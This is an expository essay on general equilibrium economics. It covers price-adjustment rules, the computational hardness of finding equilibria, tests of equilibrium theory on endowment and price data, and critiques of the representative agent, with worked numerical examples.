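Goeree and Lindsay, in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, repeated the experiment of Anderson and colleagues and also found oscillating prices, which made the outcome less efficient and less equal. They then changed the market so that participants submitted schedules of how much they would buy at various relative prices, instead of posting single offers, and a computer calculated the prices at which the schedules balanced. Prices quickly converged to equilibrium. In Scarf's economy, an honest schedule in this kind of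 market is at least as good for a participant as any other, whatever other people submit. If everyone else submits an honest schedule, she also can't change the relative price at which she trades, though Goeree and Lindsay point out that this second property depends on the particular numbers in the example.

### Adjustment rules that converge

The computer in Goeree and Lindsay's market can find the equilibrium with a rule proposed by the mathematician Stephen Smale in 1976. Fix the price of one good and let the others change according to

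dp/dt = −(∂Z/∂p)⁻¹ Z(p)

By the chain rule, excess demand then changes at the rate (∂Z/∂p)(dp/dt), which equals −Z(p). All excess demands and supplies shrink at the same proportional rate until all markets clear. This is a continuous form of Newton's method for solving equations. It finds the equilibrium in Scarf's economy from any positive starting prices, and in other economies it works from almost all starting prices under suitable conditions. It can fail if the matrix ∂Z/∂p stops being invertible along the way.

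Smale's rule needs far more information than tâtonnement. With 100 goods, tâtonnement uses 99 excess demands, and Smale's rule also uses the 99 × 99 = 9,801 rates at which they respond to prices. It can also move a price in the opposite direction to the excess demand for that good. At prices (2, 0.5, 1) in Scarf's economy, the first good is in excess demand, but Smale's rule lowers its price. A seller who saw customers queuing for that good would have no reason to lower its price. Nobody could follow the rule without knowing how every market responds to every price, so it is better suited to computing equilibria than to describing how markets behave.

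Saari and Carl Simon asked in 1978 how much of this information a rule could do without. They required the rule to reach an equilibrium from nearby prices in any economy, and found that it needs almost all of the responses. The two-good economy with three equilibria helps to explain why. To converge to the outer equilibria, a rule has to raise the price of the first good when that good is in excess demand, but to converge to the middle equilibrium it has to lower the price. The rule must therefore use the slope of excess demand as well as its level. With more goods there are many slopes, and the SMD results allow them to take almost any values, so the slopes a rule uses don't determine the ones it leaves out.

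Convergence is even harder to guarantee when prices change in steps. Ackerman reports a 1985 result of Saari's on price-adjustment rules that use excess demands and their derivatives from any fixed number of past periods. For every such rule, there are economies in which prices fail to converge from a whole region of starting prices.

Kemp-Benedict (2018), in *Second-Order, Dissipative Tâtonnement*, considers this degree of instability implausible, because most people find roughly the same prices in the shops from one week to the next. He proposes a rule that needs only local information, in which some sellers respond to excess demand and others copy the previous period's average price change. Prices then behave like a swinging weight with friction, and if they cycle between two price vectors, more friction keeps the cycle small. But Kemp-Benedict designed the rule for economies whose equilibrium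 is already stable in continuous time. In Scarf's economy, the delayed response would turn the orbits near equilibrium into outward spirals, however strong the friction.

A different approach lets people trade before prices have settled. Dognini (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle*, traces it to Francis Edgeworth's work of 1881. If everyone trades at common prices, accepts only trades that make them better off, and keeps trading as long as such trades remain, the economy moves towards an efficient allocation. Smale proved a version of this in 1976, under a condition related to the cost of trading. Because trade changes what people own, the outcome depends on the order of trades and is generally not the equilibrium for the original endowments. Dognini therefore treats trade as a random process and calculates a distribution of outcomes.

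Even then, the requirement that trade doesn't stop is hard to meet. At the start of Scarf's economy, no two consumers can make a trade that benefits both. For example, consumer 1 wants the second good, which consumer 2 has, but she can offer only the first good, which he has no use for. Either all three consumers must trade at once, or someone must accept a useless good in the hope of exchanging it later.

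### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

If markets don't reliably find an equilibrium, we can ask whether a computer could. Mantel had already concluded that no general method for finding one could avoid fixed points. Computer scientists have since measured the difficulty of the problem by how the time needed to solve it grows with its size. They consider a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time is at most some fixed power of the size.

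*Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025) reports, in a review of known results, that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for economies in which all consumers want goods in fixed proportions, as in Scarf's. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, because a path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere, although the path may be enormously long. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Finding a Brouwer fixed point is also PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PPAD-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that none does.

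Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis argued for a separate limit on decentralized rules, in which the price of each good depends only on the history of its own price and excess demand. In general, no such rule can reach an equilibrium in polynomial time. Goktas and colleagues conclude from this that Smale's rule and many others cannot justify the idea that markets reach equilibrium.

These results concern the hardest cases, and equilibria are easier to find in some large classes of economies. Bruno Codenotti and colleagues showed that a step-by-step version of tâtonnement finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time if a higher price for one good never lowers excess demand for another. Goktas and colleagues extended this to economies whose aggregate demand satisfies the weak axiom, provided that demand doesn't respond too sharply to prices. They used a modified rule called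 mirror extratâtonnement. The auctioneer first takes a trial step, as in ordinary tâtonnement, and asks for excess demand at the trial prices. She then returns to the original prices and uses that excess demand to take the real step.

A simplified example shows why this helps in Scarf's economy. Near equilibrium, the arrows point at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current prices. If a step is half as long as that line, then by Pythagoras's theorem an ordinary step leaves prices about 12 percent further from equilibrium, so step-by-step tâtonnement spirals outwards. The arrow at the trial prices has turned a little, so it points slightly inwards when followed from the original prices. Following it from there brings prices about 10 percent closer to equilibrium.

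Goktas and colleagues prove that their rule converges in Scarf's economy in polynomial time, and describe it as the first decentralized step-by-step rule known to do so. It also converged in all their simulated economies, including some with fixed-proportion preferences. These economies had 500 or 1,000 goods and 600 to 1,000 consumers. This doesn't contradict the hardness results because, outside the easier classes, the guarantee requires that excess demand not change too abruptly along the price path, and this is hard to check before running the rule. In the main experiments, they first searched for a step size small enough to meet the condition.

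## Whether general equilibrium theory can be tested

Many economists concluded from the SMD theorem that no market data could refute general equilibrium theory. If utility maximizers can produce almost any aggregate excess demand function, economists could not tell whether people maximize utility even if they knew total demand at every price. *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory* (Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues, 2002) quotes Kenneth Arrow's conclusion that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications".

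This would be a serious failing by Samuelson's standard. He called a theorem meaningful only if data could conceivably refute it, at least under ideal conditions. In *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, Brown (1997) adopts this standard and argues that part of the theory meets it.

### Which data economists can observe

The SMD theorem keeps endowments fixed while prices vary. To observe excess demand under these conditions, an economist would have to record what people want to trade at prices that don't clear the markets. Economists can seldom do this, because the prices they observe are usually equilibrium prices, at which excess demand is zero by definition.

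Equilibrium prices change because something else changes, such as the harvest, so economists can at least hope to observe how these prices depend on endowments. The equilibrium manifold is the set of combinations of prices and endowments at which markets clear.

The equilibrium manifold is more restricted than excess demand at fixed endowments, because the same consumers' preferences must explain every observation. In his proof, Debreu chooses preferences to fit a single function of prices. When endowments change, excess demand becomes a different function of prices, but preferences must stay the same. In *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, Brown and Matzkin (1996) showed that this requirement makes the theory refutable.

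### Two harvests that refute the theory

Brown and Matzkin's proof uses an example in which every possible division of the goods makes somebody's choices inconsistent. The following example works the same way, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Emma and Felix trade apples and pears after each of two harvests. In each pair of numbers, the first is for apples and the second for pears.

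| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emma owns | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Felix owns | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Total | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Equilibrium prices | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Emma's income | 4 | 4 |
| Felix's income | 3 | 3 |

Nobody records who eats what, but there is only one pear in year 1, so Emma spends at most 1 on pears and buys at least 1.5 apples. Her bundle would cost at most 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 at year 2 prices, so she could afford it in year 2 with money to spare. By the same reasoning, her year 2 bundle contains at most one apple and would have cost at most 3.5 in year 1. She therefore violates the weak axiom however she and Felix divide the fruit, so no utility functions can account for these prices.

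### Eliminating the unobserved quantities

Brown and Matzkin's general method starts from Afriat's work on individual consumers. Suppose a consumer buys x at prices p and x' at prices p'. A concave utility function can account for these purchases if and only if there are utility levels V and V' and positive numbers λ and λ' such that

V ≤ V' + λ' p' · (x − x')

V' ≤ V + λ p · (x' − x)

Here λ is the extra utility she would get from one more unit of income. The inequalities hold because a concave function lies below its tangents, so a straight-line extrapolation from one bundle never underestimates the utility of the other. With more observations, each pair of observations gives two inequalities.

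Adding the two inequalities gives

0 ≤ λ' p' · (x − x') + λ p · (x' − x)

For Emma, both p' · (x − x') and p · (x' − x) are at most −0.5, so no positive λ and λ' work.

Brown and Matzkin combine three sets of conditions:

- Afriat's inequalities for each consumer
- each consumer's budget equation
- for each observation, the requirement that purchases add up to the total endowment.

The economist observes prices, individual incomes and total endowments. The unknowns are each person's purchases, utility levels and λ's. If purchases were known, Afriat's inequalities would be linear in the remaining unknowns, and a computer could check them in polynomial time. Because purchases are unknown, the inequalities contain products of unknowns and are polynomial rather than linear.

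The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem states that a finite procedure can remove the unknowns from any such system and leave polynomial conditions on the observed quantities alone. For example, if a isn't zero, the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution x exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0, a condition that doesn't contain x. The equilibrium conditions could be satisfied by no data, all data, or only some data. Any economy with an equilibrium rules out the first possibility, and an example like Emma and Felix's rules out the second, so the theory is testable.

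The elimination is short for the two harvests. Keep the endowments, but let the more plentiful fruit cost t times as much as the other in each year, so that prices are (t, 1) in year 1 and (1, t) in year 2. Emma's income is 2t in both years. If she buys y pears in year 1, she also buys 2 − y/t apples, and at year 2 prices this bundle costs

2 + y(t − 1/t)

If t is greater than 1, the cost is highest at y = 1, where it is still below her income by (t − 1)²/t. The same holds for her year 2 bundle, so she violates the weak axiom. If t is less than 1, the data fit an economy in which nobody trades. Felix eats one of each fruit every year, and Emma eats her own two apples and then her own two pears. Each of her bundles would cost 2 in the other year, which is more than her income. If t = 1, the data fit consumers who don't mind which fruit they eat. The only remaining condition, which contains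 no unknowns, is therefore t ≤ 1, meaning that the more plentiful fruit can't be the more expensive one.

Larger problems are much harder. In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. *Automated Economic Reasoning with Quantifier Elimination* (2024) describes software for such eliminations, with Mathematica and REDLOG as examples.

 

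Brown and Matzkin derived explicit conditions, which they call the weak axiom of revealed equilibrium, for pairs of observations. If any pair violates them, the data refute the theory. Three or more observations can satisfy the conditions in every pair and still be inconsistent with the theory. Carvajal (2005), in *Testable restrictions of general equilibrium in production economies*, showed that the theory remains testable when the economy also produces goods, even if nobody observes how much it produces.

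The test doesn't require a unique equilibrium, because it checks only whether the observed prices are equilibrium prices. Brown and Chris Shannon proved that data of this kind can't refute stability either, in economies where relative incomes don't depend on prices. If a finite set of observed prices, incomes and total demands is consistent with utility maximization, it is also consistent with utility-maximizing consumers whose total demand obeys the law of demand near each observed equilibrium. Each of these equilibria is then locally unique, and nearby prices converge to it under tâtonnement. The experiments on Scarf's economy could test stability because they recorded prices away from equilibrium.

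### Small changes in endowments

Chiappori and colleagues derive conditions for small changes, similar to the Slutsky conditions for one consumer. Suppose consumer i receives one more unit of good k. The supply of good k rises by one, and her income rises by pₖ, which she spends according to her income responses mⁱ. Excess demand therefore changes by pₖmⁱ − eₖ, where eₖ is one unit of good k. Prices have to move to offset this, so

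(∂Z/∂p)(∂p/∂ωₖⁱ) = eₖ − pₖmⁱ

The matrix ∂Z/∂p can be almost anything, by Sonnenschein's result, but it is the same whichever consumer receives the good. This restricts how prices can respond. If one unit of good k moves from consumer h to consumer i, the total supply doesn't change, and the right-hand side becomes pₖ(mʰ − mⁱ). The effect on prices is therefore proportional to the value of the goods transferred. If an apple costs twice as much as a pear, moving a small quantity of apples from Felix to Emma must change prices twice as much as moving the same quantity of pears.

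This condition follows from the assumption that each person's demand depends only on prices and their own income, so it doesn't require utility maximization. Chiappori and colleagues show how restrictive it is with a formula in which the relative price of two goods is a ratio of two linear functions of everyone's endowments. With ten consumers, the formula has 39 free coefficients, and the condition reduces these to 12. Utility maximization adds further restrictions through Slutsky symmetry.

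### Recovering preferences from prices

Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (1999), in *The identification of preferences from equilibrium prices*, prove that under certain conditions the way equilibrium prices depend on endowments also reveals each consumer's preferences.

An economist first finds each person's income responses. If Emma receives exactly the bundle she would have bought with its value in money, she keeps it all and prices don't change. The economist can therefore look for the small addition to her endowment that leaves prices unchanged. That addition, scaled to be worth one unit of money, is her list of income responses, m.

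They then use Slutsky symmetry to work out what she buys. Differentiating the symmetry condition for goods j and k with respect to her income w gives

∂mₖ/∂pⱼ − ∂mⱼ/∂pₖ = xₖ · ∂mⱼ/∂w − xⱼ · ∂mₖ/∂w

The only unknowns left in this equation are her purchases xⱼ and xₖ. Differentiating again gives a second equation in the same two unknowns, and the two equations usually determine both. Repeating this for other goods gives her whole demand function, and with it her preferences over the bundles she buys in the observed equilibria.

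The method requires at least three goods. Her income responses must also change as she gets richer, and at different proportional rates for at least two goods, since otherwise the two equations contain the same information. Homothetic preferences fail this condition, because someone who buys goods in the same proportions at every income has constant income responses.

In a two-good example, suppose one consumer has the utility function log(x − ε) + log(y + ε) and another has log(x + ε) + log(y − ε), where ε is a small number. If ε is zero, each spends half of their income on each good. If ε is positive, the first consumer buys more of the first good than when ε is zero, and the second buys less of it by the same amount. Total demand is the same for every ε, whatever their incomes, so ε can't be inferred from equilibrium prices.

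When the condition holds, the result is almost the reverse of the SMD theorem, since one can infer each member's tastes from the prices of the whole economy. Carvajal and Riascos (2004), in *Global identification from the equilibrium manifold under incomplete markets*, extend identification to individual demands at all prices and incomes, even when some markets are missing. Recovering preferences in practice would be very difficult, because the second equation uses third derivatives of equilibrium prices with respect to endowments, which would be hard to estimate from real data.

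### Rizvi's objection

Rizvi (2006), in *The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu Results after Thirty Years*, replies that Brown and Matzkin's result changes little in practice. Their restrictions concern individual budgets and incomes, while economists use general equilibrium models to explain aggregate data.

Chiappori and colleagues agree that aggregate data alone aren't enough to test the theory, at least for small changes. They suppose that an economist observes only total endowments and equilibrium prices. If there are at least as many consumers as goods and a mild regularity condition holds, utility maximizers can account for any sufficiently smooth relationship between endowments and prices near a given point. This is true even if everyone owns an equal share of the total.

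Without the income figures, the prices and total harvests in Emma and Felix's example no longer refute the theory. Emma might have had an income of 6 in year 1 and bought (2.5, 1), leaving (0.5, 0) for Felix. In year 2 she might have had an income of 1 and bought (1, 0), leaving (0, 3) for him. In the year each was poor, neither could have afforded the bundle they bought in the other year, so both people's choices are consistent with the theory.

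However, a test may need very little information about individuals. If everyone's share of total income is the same in both years, the totals refute the theory, however many consumers there are. Total income is 7 in each year, so nobody's income changes. Anyone who buys more apples than pears in year 1 and more pears than apples in year 2 violates the weak axiom, because each bundle would be cheaper in the other year. To satisfy the axiom, a person must buy at least as many pears as apples in year 1, or at least as many apples as pears in year 2. Only one pear is available in year 1, so the people who meet the first condition buy at most one apple between them and spend at most 3. Similarly, those who meet the second condition spend at most 3 in year 2. Together they have at most 6 of the total income of 7, so somebody else must violate the axiom. This doesn't contradict the negative result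 for aggregate data, which covers only small changes.

Rizvi is therefore right that economists can't use prices and totals to test the theory without some knowledge of how income is distributed. But this limit comes from the data they choose to use, and it doesn't make the theory irrefutable. Chiappori and colleagues point out that many data sets record individual incomes, though few record endowments.

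Other obstacles may matter more. The tests assume that tastes stay the same between observations. People also save and borrow, so prices in successive years may belong to a single equilibrium over time instead of separate ones. In a large economy, one person's endowment has almost no effect on prices, which makes the conditions for small changes hard to check.

Chiappori and colleagues don't apply their conditions to data, but they suggest looking at small groups. In some village studies, researchers record each family's crop and the local prices, which is the information needed to apply the theory. Households could also work, because when their members divide private goods efficiently, the result coincides with a market equilibrium. In a large economy, economists could treat each of a few classes of similar people as a single consumer.

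The laboratory experiments on Scarf's economy allow a more direct test, because the researchers knew the equilibrium in advance. The drift away from it in the California Institute of Technology sessions is evidence against competitive equilibrium as a description of those markets. Brown and Matzkin's test is easier to pass, because it rejects the theory only if no preferences could account for the observed prices.

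## The representative agent and its critics

Since the late 1970s, many macroeconomic models have replaced all of an economy's consumers with a representative agent, a fictitious person who maximizes utility and whose choices equal the population's total choices. The SMD theorem shows that even if every real consumer maximizes utility, their total choices need not match those of any single utility maximizer.

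### How macroeconomics came to rely on one consumer

The idea of a representative agent is older than macroeconomics. In 1881 Edgeworth used a "representative particular" to stand for a class of similar traders, and in 1890 Alfred Marshall wrote about a representative firm. Kirman points out that Edgeworth had two representatives, who traded with each other, while modern models commonly have only one.

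These models spread after 1976, when Robert Lucas criticized how economists evaluated policy. Economists had been fitting equations, such as one linking consumption to income, to past data and using them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends on their expectations, which depend on policy. A new policy can therefore change the equations that economists use to predict its effects.

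Lucas and Sargent made this case against the large models of the time in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1979). In the late 1960s those models predicted that the United States could keep unemployment at 4 percent if it accepted 4 percent inflation. According to Lucas and Sargent, if the models had been right, the inflationary policies of the 1970s would have produced the lowest average unemployment of any decade since the 1940s, but they produced the highest since the 1930s.

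The remedy was to give macroeconomics "microfoundations". Economists would start from people's preferences and the available technology, which presumably don't change with policy, and work out how people would respond to a new policy. But the SMD theorem implies that a model with many different consumers can have several equilibria, or prices that never settle, so economists can't simply compare the equilibrium before a policy with the one after it.

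An economy with one consumer has a unique, stable equilibrium if her indifference surfaces are smooth. Markets clear only if she wants to keep exactly what she owns, and she does only when relative prices match the rates at which she is willing to swap goods at that bundle. With smooth indifference surfaces, there is just one such set of relative prices, and tâtonnement reaches it. Kirman thinks macroeconomists adopted the representative agent because they wanted both maximizing individuals and a unique, stable equilibrium, and saw no other way to have both.

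### Gorman's condition

Some populations behave like a single consumer. In 1953, William Gorman worked out the conditions under which total demand depends only on prices and total income, regardless of how that income is distributed.

If total demand doesn't depend on how income is divided, moving a dollar from one person to another can't change it, so both must spend an extra dollar in the same way. This must hold for every combination of incomes. A person with an income of 10 must spend the extra dollar as another person would with an income of 20 or 1,000, so the way people spend it can't vary with income. A graph of a person's purchases of a good against her income, which economists call an Engel curve, must therefore be a straight line, and different people's lines for the same good must be parallel.

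We can also express the condition in terms of utility. Let vⁱ(p, w) be the highest utility that consumer i can reach at prices p with income w. Gorman's form is

vⁱ(p, w) = aⁱ(p) + b(p)w

where the function aⁱ can differ between people but b is the same for everyone. To find demand, recall that a one-cent rise in the price of good j costs a consumer one cent for each unit she buys. If she receives that much extra money, her utility stays the same, so ∂vⁱ/∂pⱼ + xⱼⁱ · ∂vⁱ/∂w = 0. Solving for her purchases gives

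xⱼⁱ = −(∂aⁱ/∂pⱼ)/b − w(∂b/∂pⱼ)/b

The first term doesn't depend on income, and the second is the same multiple of income for everyone. Total demand therefore depends on individual incomes only through their sum, W. It is the demand of a single consumer whose utility is Σaⁱ(p) + b(p)W. Her utility is the sum of everyone's utilities, so she can't prefer a change that makes everybody worse off.

For example, suppose Grace always buys two apples first, Hugo always buys two pears first, and each then spends half of the remaining money on each fruit. If both fruits cost 1 and each person has 10, Grace buys 6 apples and 4 pears, and Hugo buys 4 apples and 6 pears. If Hugo gives Grace 4, she buys 8 apples and 6 pears, and he buys 2 apples and 4 pears. Together they buy 10 of each fruit before and after the transfer. Their representative buys two of each fruit first and then spends half of the rest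 on each.

This works only if Grace and Hugo can afford their first two pieces of fruit. If Grace has an income of 1, she buys one apple and would spend another unit of income entirely on apples. For the condition to hold at all incomes, down to zero, every Engel curve must start from zero, because someone without money can't buy anything. Parallel lines that start from the same point coincide, so everyone must then have the same homothetic preferences.

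### Eisenberg's condition

Edmund Eisenberg found a different condition in *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958; journal version 1961). The condition allows people to have different tastes but requires homothetic preferences and a fixed share of total income for each person. According to the 1961 abstract, it was already well known that ordinary concave utility functions don't guarantee consistent total demand.

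The proof is short. With homothetic preferences, we can measure utility so that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. Let cⁱ(p) be the cost of one unit of utility for consumer i. The cheapest bundle that provides this unit contains ∂cⁱ/∂pⱼ of good j. If her share of total income is sᵢ, she can afford sᵢW/cⁱ(p) units of utility, so she buys

xⱼⁱ = sᵢW(∂cⁱ/∂pⱼ)/cⁱ = sᵢW · ∂(log cⁱ)/∂pⱼ

Adding over consumers gives

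Xⱼ = W · ∂(log C)/∂pⱼ, where log C = Σ sᵢ log cⁱ

This aggregate demand is that of a single consumer who pays C(p) for each unit of utility, where C is a weighted geometric mean of the individual cost functions. Like them, C doubles when all prices double and is concave, which makes it the cost function of a consumer with homothetic preferences. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of her utility is a weighted average of the logarithms of everybody's utilities, so she too can't prefer a change that everyone dislikes.

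Carla eats two apples with each pear, and Dan eats one apple with every two pears. If each of them owns five apples and five pears, their incomes are always equal, so they meet Eisenberg's condition. When the price of apples doubles, their total demand for apples falls from 10 to 9.75 and their total demand for pears rises from 10 to 10.5.

A higher apple price hurts Carla more than Dan because she eats more apples, so her purchases fall relative to his, and his proportions count for more in the total. The representative therefore replaces some apples with pears, although Carla and Dan never change their own proportions. An economist who took this willingness to substitute as a fact about individuals would be wrong about both of them.

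Kirman thinks most economists would find such conditions too special to be plausible. Household budget studies support him on preferences. Ernst Engel found in the nineteenth century that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food, and many later studies have confirmed this. If preferences were homothetic, people would spend the same share at every income. Income shares aren't fixed either, since price changes affect workers, landlords and shareholders differently.

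### Policies that change the representative

Kirman first objects that economists generally have no formal justification for treating a population as a single maximizer. His theorem with Koch shows that assuming people are more alike doesn't provide one. Economists who assume a representative agent are therefore assuming the uniqueness and stability of equilibrium that they had hoped to derive from individual behaviour.

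Some economists defend the representative agent by supposing that the economy is always close to equilibrium. If it strays, traders notice opportunities for profit and bring it back, so a single consumer describes its path well enough. Kirman replies that these traders must differ from one another, at least in what they know, or there would be nothing for them to exploit. Economists would then have to prove that the trading leads back to equilibrium, which they can't do in general. He also points out that a lone consumer has nobody to trade with, so the model is badly suited to problems like unemployment, which he regards as failures of coordination between people.

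His second objection is that even when a representative exists, a policy can make a different one necessary. Suppose Carla and Dan each have an income of 10 and both fruits cost 1. Together they buy 10 apples. A tax then moves 5 from Dan to Carla. Prices and total income haven't changed, so the old representative would still buy 10 apples. But Carla now buys 10 and Dan buys 1.67, or 11.67 in total. We can construct a new representative for the new income shares, but only if we know how Carla and Dan each spend their income.

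Kirman gives a financial example from Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe, who studied whether margin requirements (limits on buying shares with borrowed money) make share prices less volatile. In their model, the requirements affect only some investors. A representative agent that matches total behaviour before a change in the requirements therefore gives misleading predictions about behaviour afterwards.

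Lucas criticised the older models because their equations might not hold after a change in policy. A similar criticism applies to models with a representative agent. Real people's preferences may well stay the same when policy changes, but the representative's may not, because they also depend on how income is distributed and on whom a rule affects.

### A representative with whom everyone disagrees

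Economists also use the representative to judge policies, concluding that a tax reform is good for society if she prefers its outcome. Kirman's third objection is that she may prefer a change that makes everyone she represents worse off, even if her choices match the population's total choices exactly. He credits Michael Jerison with the first numerical example, from 1984, in which two consumers have preferences similar to Cobb–Douglas and receive fixed shares of total income.

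A simpler example has two people, Irene and Jack, whose incomes are always equal. At first each has an income of 10, a cup of coffee or a glass of milk costs 1, and a cup of tea costs 1.5. Irene wants as many cups of coffee or tea as possible and doesn't care which, so she buys ten coffees. Jack buys five coffees and five glasses of milk.

The price of coffee now rises to 2. To be as well off as before, Irene needs an income of 15, because she can switch to tea and buy ten cups for that amount. Jack also needs an income of 15, to spend 10 on coffee and 5 on milk.

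Their representative needs less. With the prices of tea and milk fixed, we can treat money spent on anything other than coffee as a second good. With two goods, a utility function can account for total demand as long as compensated purchases of coffee never rise with its price, and here they don't. To keep the representative equally well off during a small price rise, her income has to rise by the price change multiplied by total coffee purchases. Let y be income per person. While coffee is cheaper than tea, Irene buys y/p cups of coffee and Jack buys 5, so

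dy/dp = ½(y/p + 5)

With y = 10 at p = 1, the solution is y = 5√p + 5p, which is 13.62 when coffee costs 1.5. Beyond that price only Jack buys coffee, and y rises by another 1.25, to 14.87.

If Irene and Jack each have 14.9 after the price rise, the representative agent is better off than before. But Irene can afford only 9.93 cups and Jack only 4.9 glasses of milk, so both are worse off.

The representative agent needs too little compensation because the money is split equally between people with unequal losses. While coffee is cheaper than tea, Irene buys more of it than Jack, so an equal split gives her too little and him too much. She then cuts back on coffee, but he spends his surplus on milk. Together they buy less coffee than they would if each were compensated exactly, so the representative's loss looks smaller than it is. Once Irene switches to tea, further price rises hurt only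 Jack, who loses his surplus and a little more.

In this example, each person needs slightly under 1 percent more income than the representative does. The gap can be much larger. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison 1997) describes a population with equal incomes. When a price doubles, every consumer needs total income to be 56 percent higher than the representative would need. Jerison also shows that gaps this large can't occur if the representative has homothetic preferences, or if income shares are fixed and people buy more of every good as they get richer.

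The usual reasoning still holds when it relies only on comparing budgets. If the new total income could buy the old total purchases at the new prices, at least one person could afford her old bundle, so the change can't have made everybody worse off. This doesn't show that most people gained. Irene and Jack's new income couldn't buy their old purchases, which would cost 35 when they have 29.8. If the economist uses the representative's utility function to compare outcomes that a budget comparison can't rank, everyone may disagree with the resulting ranking.

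### Misleading tests

Kirman's fourth objection is that when economists use a one-consumer model to test a theory of behaviour against data, they also test the assumption that one consumer can stand for everybody. If the model fails the test, either the theory or the assumption could be wrong. In the early 1980s, for instance, Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton rejected a particular relationship between consumption and asset prices, but the mistake may have been to assume that a single person with a particular utility function could represent all consumers.

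Another case involves the permanent income hypothesis, that people base their spending on what they expect to earn in the long run. In the United States, changes in labour income tend to last, so a representative consumer who follows the hypothesis should adjust her spending strongly when her income changes. Actual total consumption is smoother than this implies. Economists responded with more elaborate accounts of how the representative consumer might interpret changes in her income. But Richard Clarida built a model in which everyone follows the hypothesis and saves for retirement, and people differ only in age. Total consumption in his model is about as smooth as in the data.

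Aggregation can also make simple behaviour look complicated. Suppose an event raises everybody's spending by 1. Each year, half of the population keeps 90 percent of its remaining increase, and the other half keeps 10 percent. The average increase is then 1, 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365 in successive years. Half of the increase disappears in the first year, but only 11 percent of what remains disappears in the third. Each person's spending depends only on their spending the year before, but a single consumer who behaved like the average would need a more complicated rule. Kirman cites work by Marco Lippi showing that long delays in national consumption data could arise in this way.

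### When a class of preferences has no representative

Macroeconomists usually write down a utility function V(x; a) rather than deriving a total demand function. Here x is consumption and a describes a person's traits, such as patience or dislike of risk. They then assume that some value of a fits the population. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) ask when people with different values of a can be represented together by a utility function of the same form.

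In their example, everyone shares the same consumption, such as a public good, and has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Someone with CRRA preferences feels the same way about a gamble over, say, a tenth of her consumption whether she is rich or poor. Her utility is

V(x; a) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)

where a is between 0 and 1, and a higher a means a stronger dislike of risk. Give each person i a weight λᵢ and add the weighted utilities to get U(x). Economists measure relative risk aversion by −xU″/U′. The first derivative of U is Σλᵢx^(−aᵢ), so this measure equals

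Σλᵢaᵢx^(−aᵢ) / Σλᵢx^(−aᵢ)

This is an average of the individual aᵢ, but its weights depend on x. As consumption grows, x^(−a) shrinks fastest for the people who dislike risk most, so they get less weight. The results for two equally weighted people, with a = 0.2 and a = 0.8, are as follows.

| Consumption x | Risk aversion of the mixture |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.24 |

The mixture becomes more tolerant of risk as it gets richer, although neither person does, so no CRRA utility function can represent the two of them. Jackson and Yariv showed a similar result for patience in an earlier paper. When we add up the utilities of people who discount the future at different constant rates, the group's plans are inconsistent over time, even though each member's are consistent.

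Their theorem for private consumption is stronger. It requires the representative's utility from average consumption to equal the average of everyone's utilities, however consumption is distributed:

Σλᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σλᵢxᵢ; ā)

The weights λᵢ add up to 1, and ā describes the representative. The equation holds for all distributions if and only if

V(x; a) = c · x + h(a)

for the people concerned and their representative, where c is a fixed list of numbers and h(ā) is the weighted average of the h(aᵢ). So utility must be linear in consumption, and differences between people can only add a constant.

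When V is differentiable, we can see why by differentiating both sides with respect to one person's consumption, xᵢ, and dividing by λᵢ. Her marginal utility must equal the representative's at average consumption. But hers depends only on her own consumption, while the representative's also depends on everyone else's, so they can be equal for every distribution only if both are constant.

When consumption is shared, a representative agent exists for every mixture of people only if utility has the form h(a)f(x) + g(x). This condition is less restrictive but still excludes CRRA utility and exponential discounting with different discount rates.

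The private-consumption result depends heavily on the condition "however consumption is distributed". Even people with identical preferences can fail the test. If two people both have the utility function √x, their average utility is 1.41 when each consumes 2, but only 1 when one consumes 4 and the other nothing, although average consumption is the same. So this part of the theorem mostly reflects that inequality lowers average utility when additional consumption is worth less to the rich. An economist who considers only efficient allocations, or only a fixed income distribution, needs only a much weaker condition, such as Eisenberg's. The problem in the CRRA calculation is harder to avoid, because everyone in it consumes the same amount.

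### Two readings of the SMD theorem

Lucas and Sargent cited Sonnenschein in support of their new approach. Keynes had concluded from the length and severity of depressions that markets, especially the labour market, don't always clear. Lucas and Sargent replied that an economy can fluctuate a great deal and still be in equilibrium, if equilibrium means only that markets clear and people act in their own interest at each moment. Based on Sonnenschein's work, they conjectured that it is "without content" to claim, in general, that a set of economic data comes from an economy in equilibrium. If so, no such data could show that an economy is out of equilibrium.

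They still wanted to find a particular equilibrium theory that data could test. In the models they described, sellers see some prices sooner than others, so they may mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product alone and produce more. Output then rises with unexpected inflation, as in the data, but a government can't exploit this systematically, because people learn to expect its policy.

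A blog essay, *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics*, objects that market clearing is the outcome of a process, not an assumption about individuals, and that the SMD results show economists can't take that process for granted. This is a fair objection to using Sonnenschein's work to defend equilibrium. The conjecture also needs a qualification, since Brown and Matzkin later showed that data on prices, endowments and individual incomes can refute the general theory.

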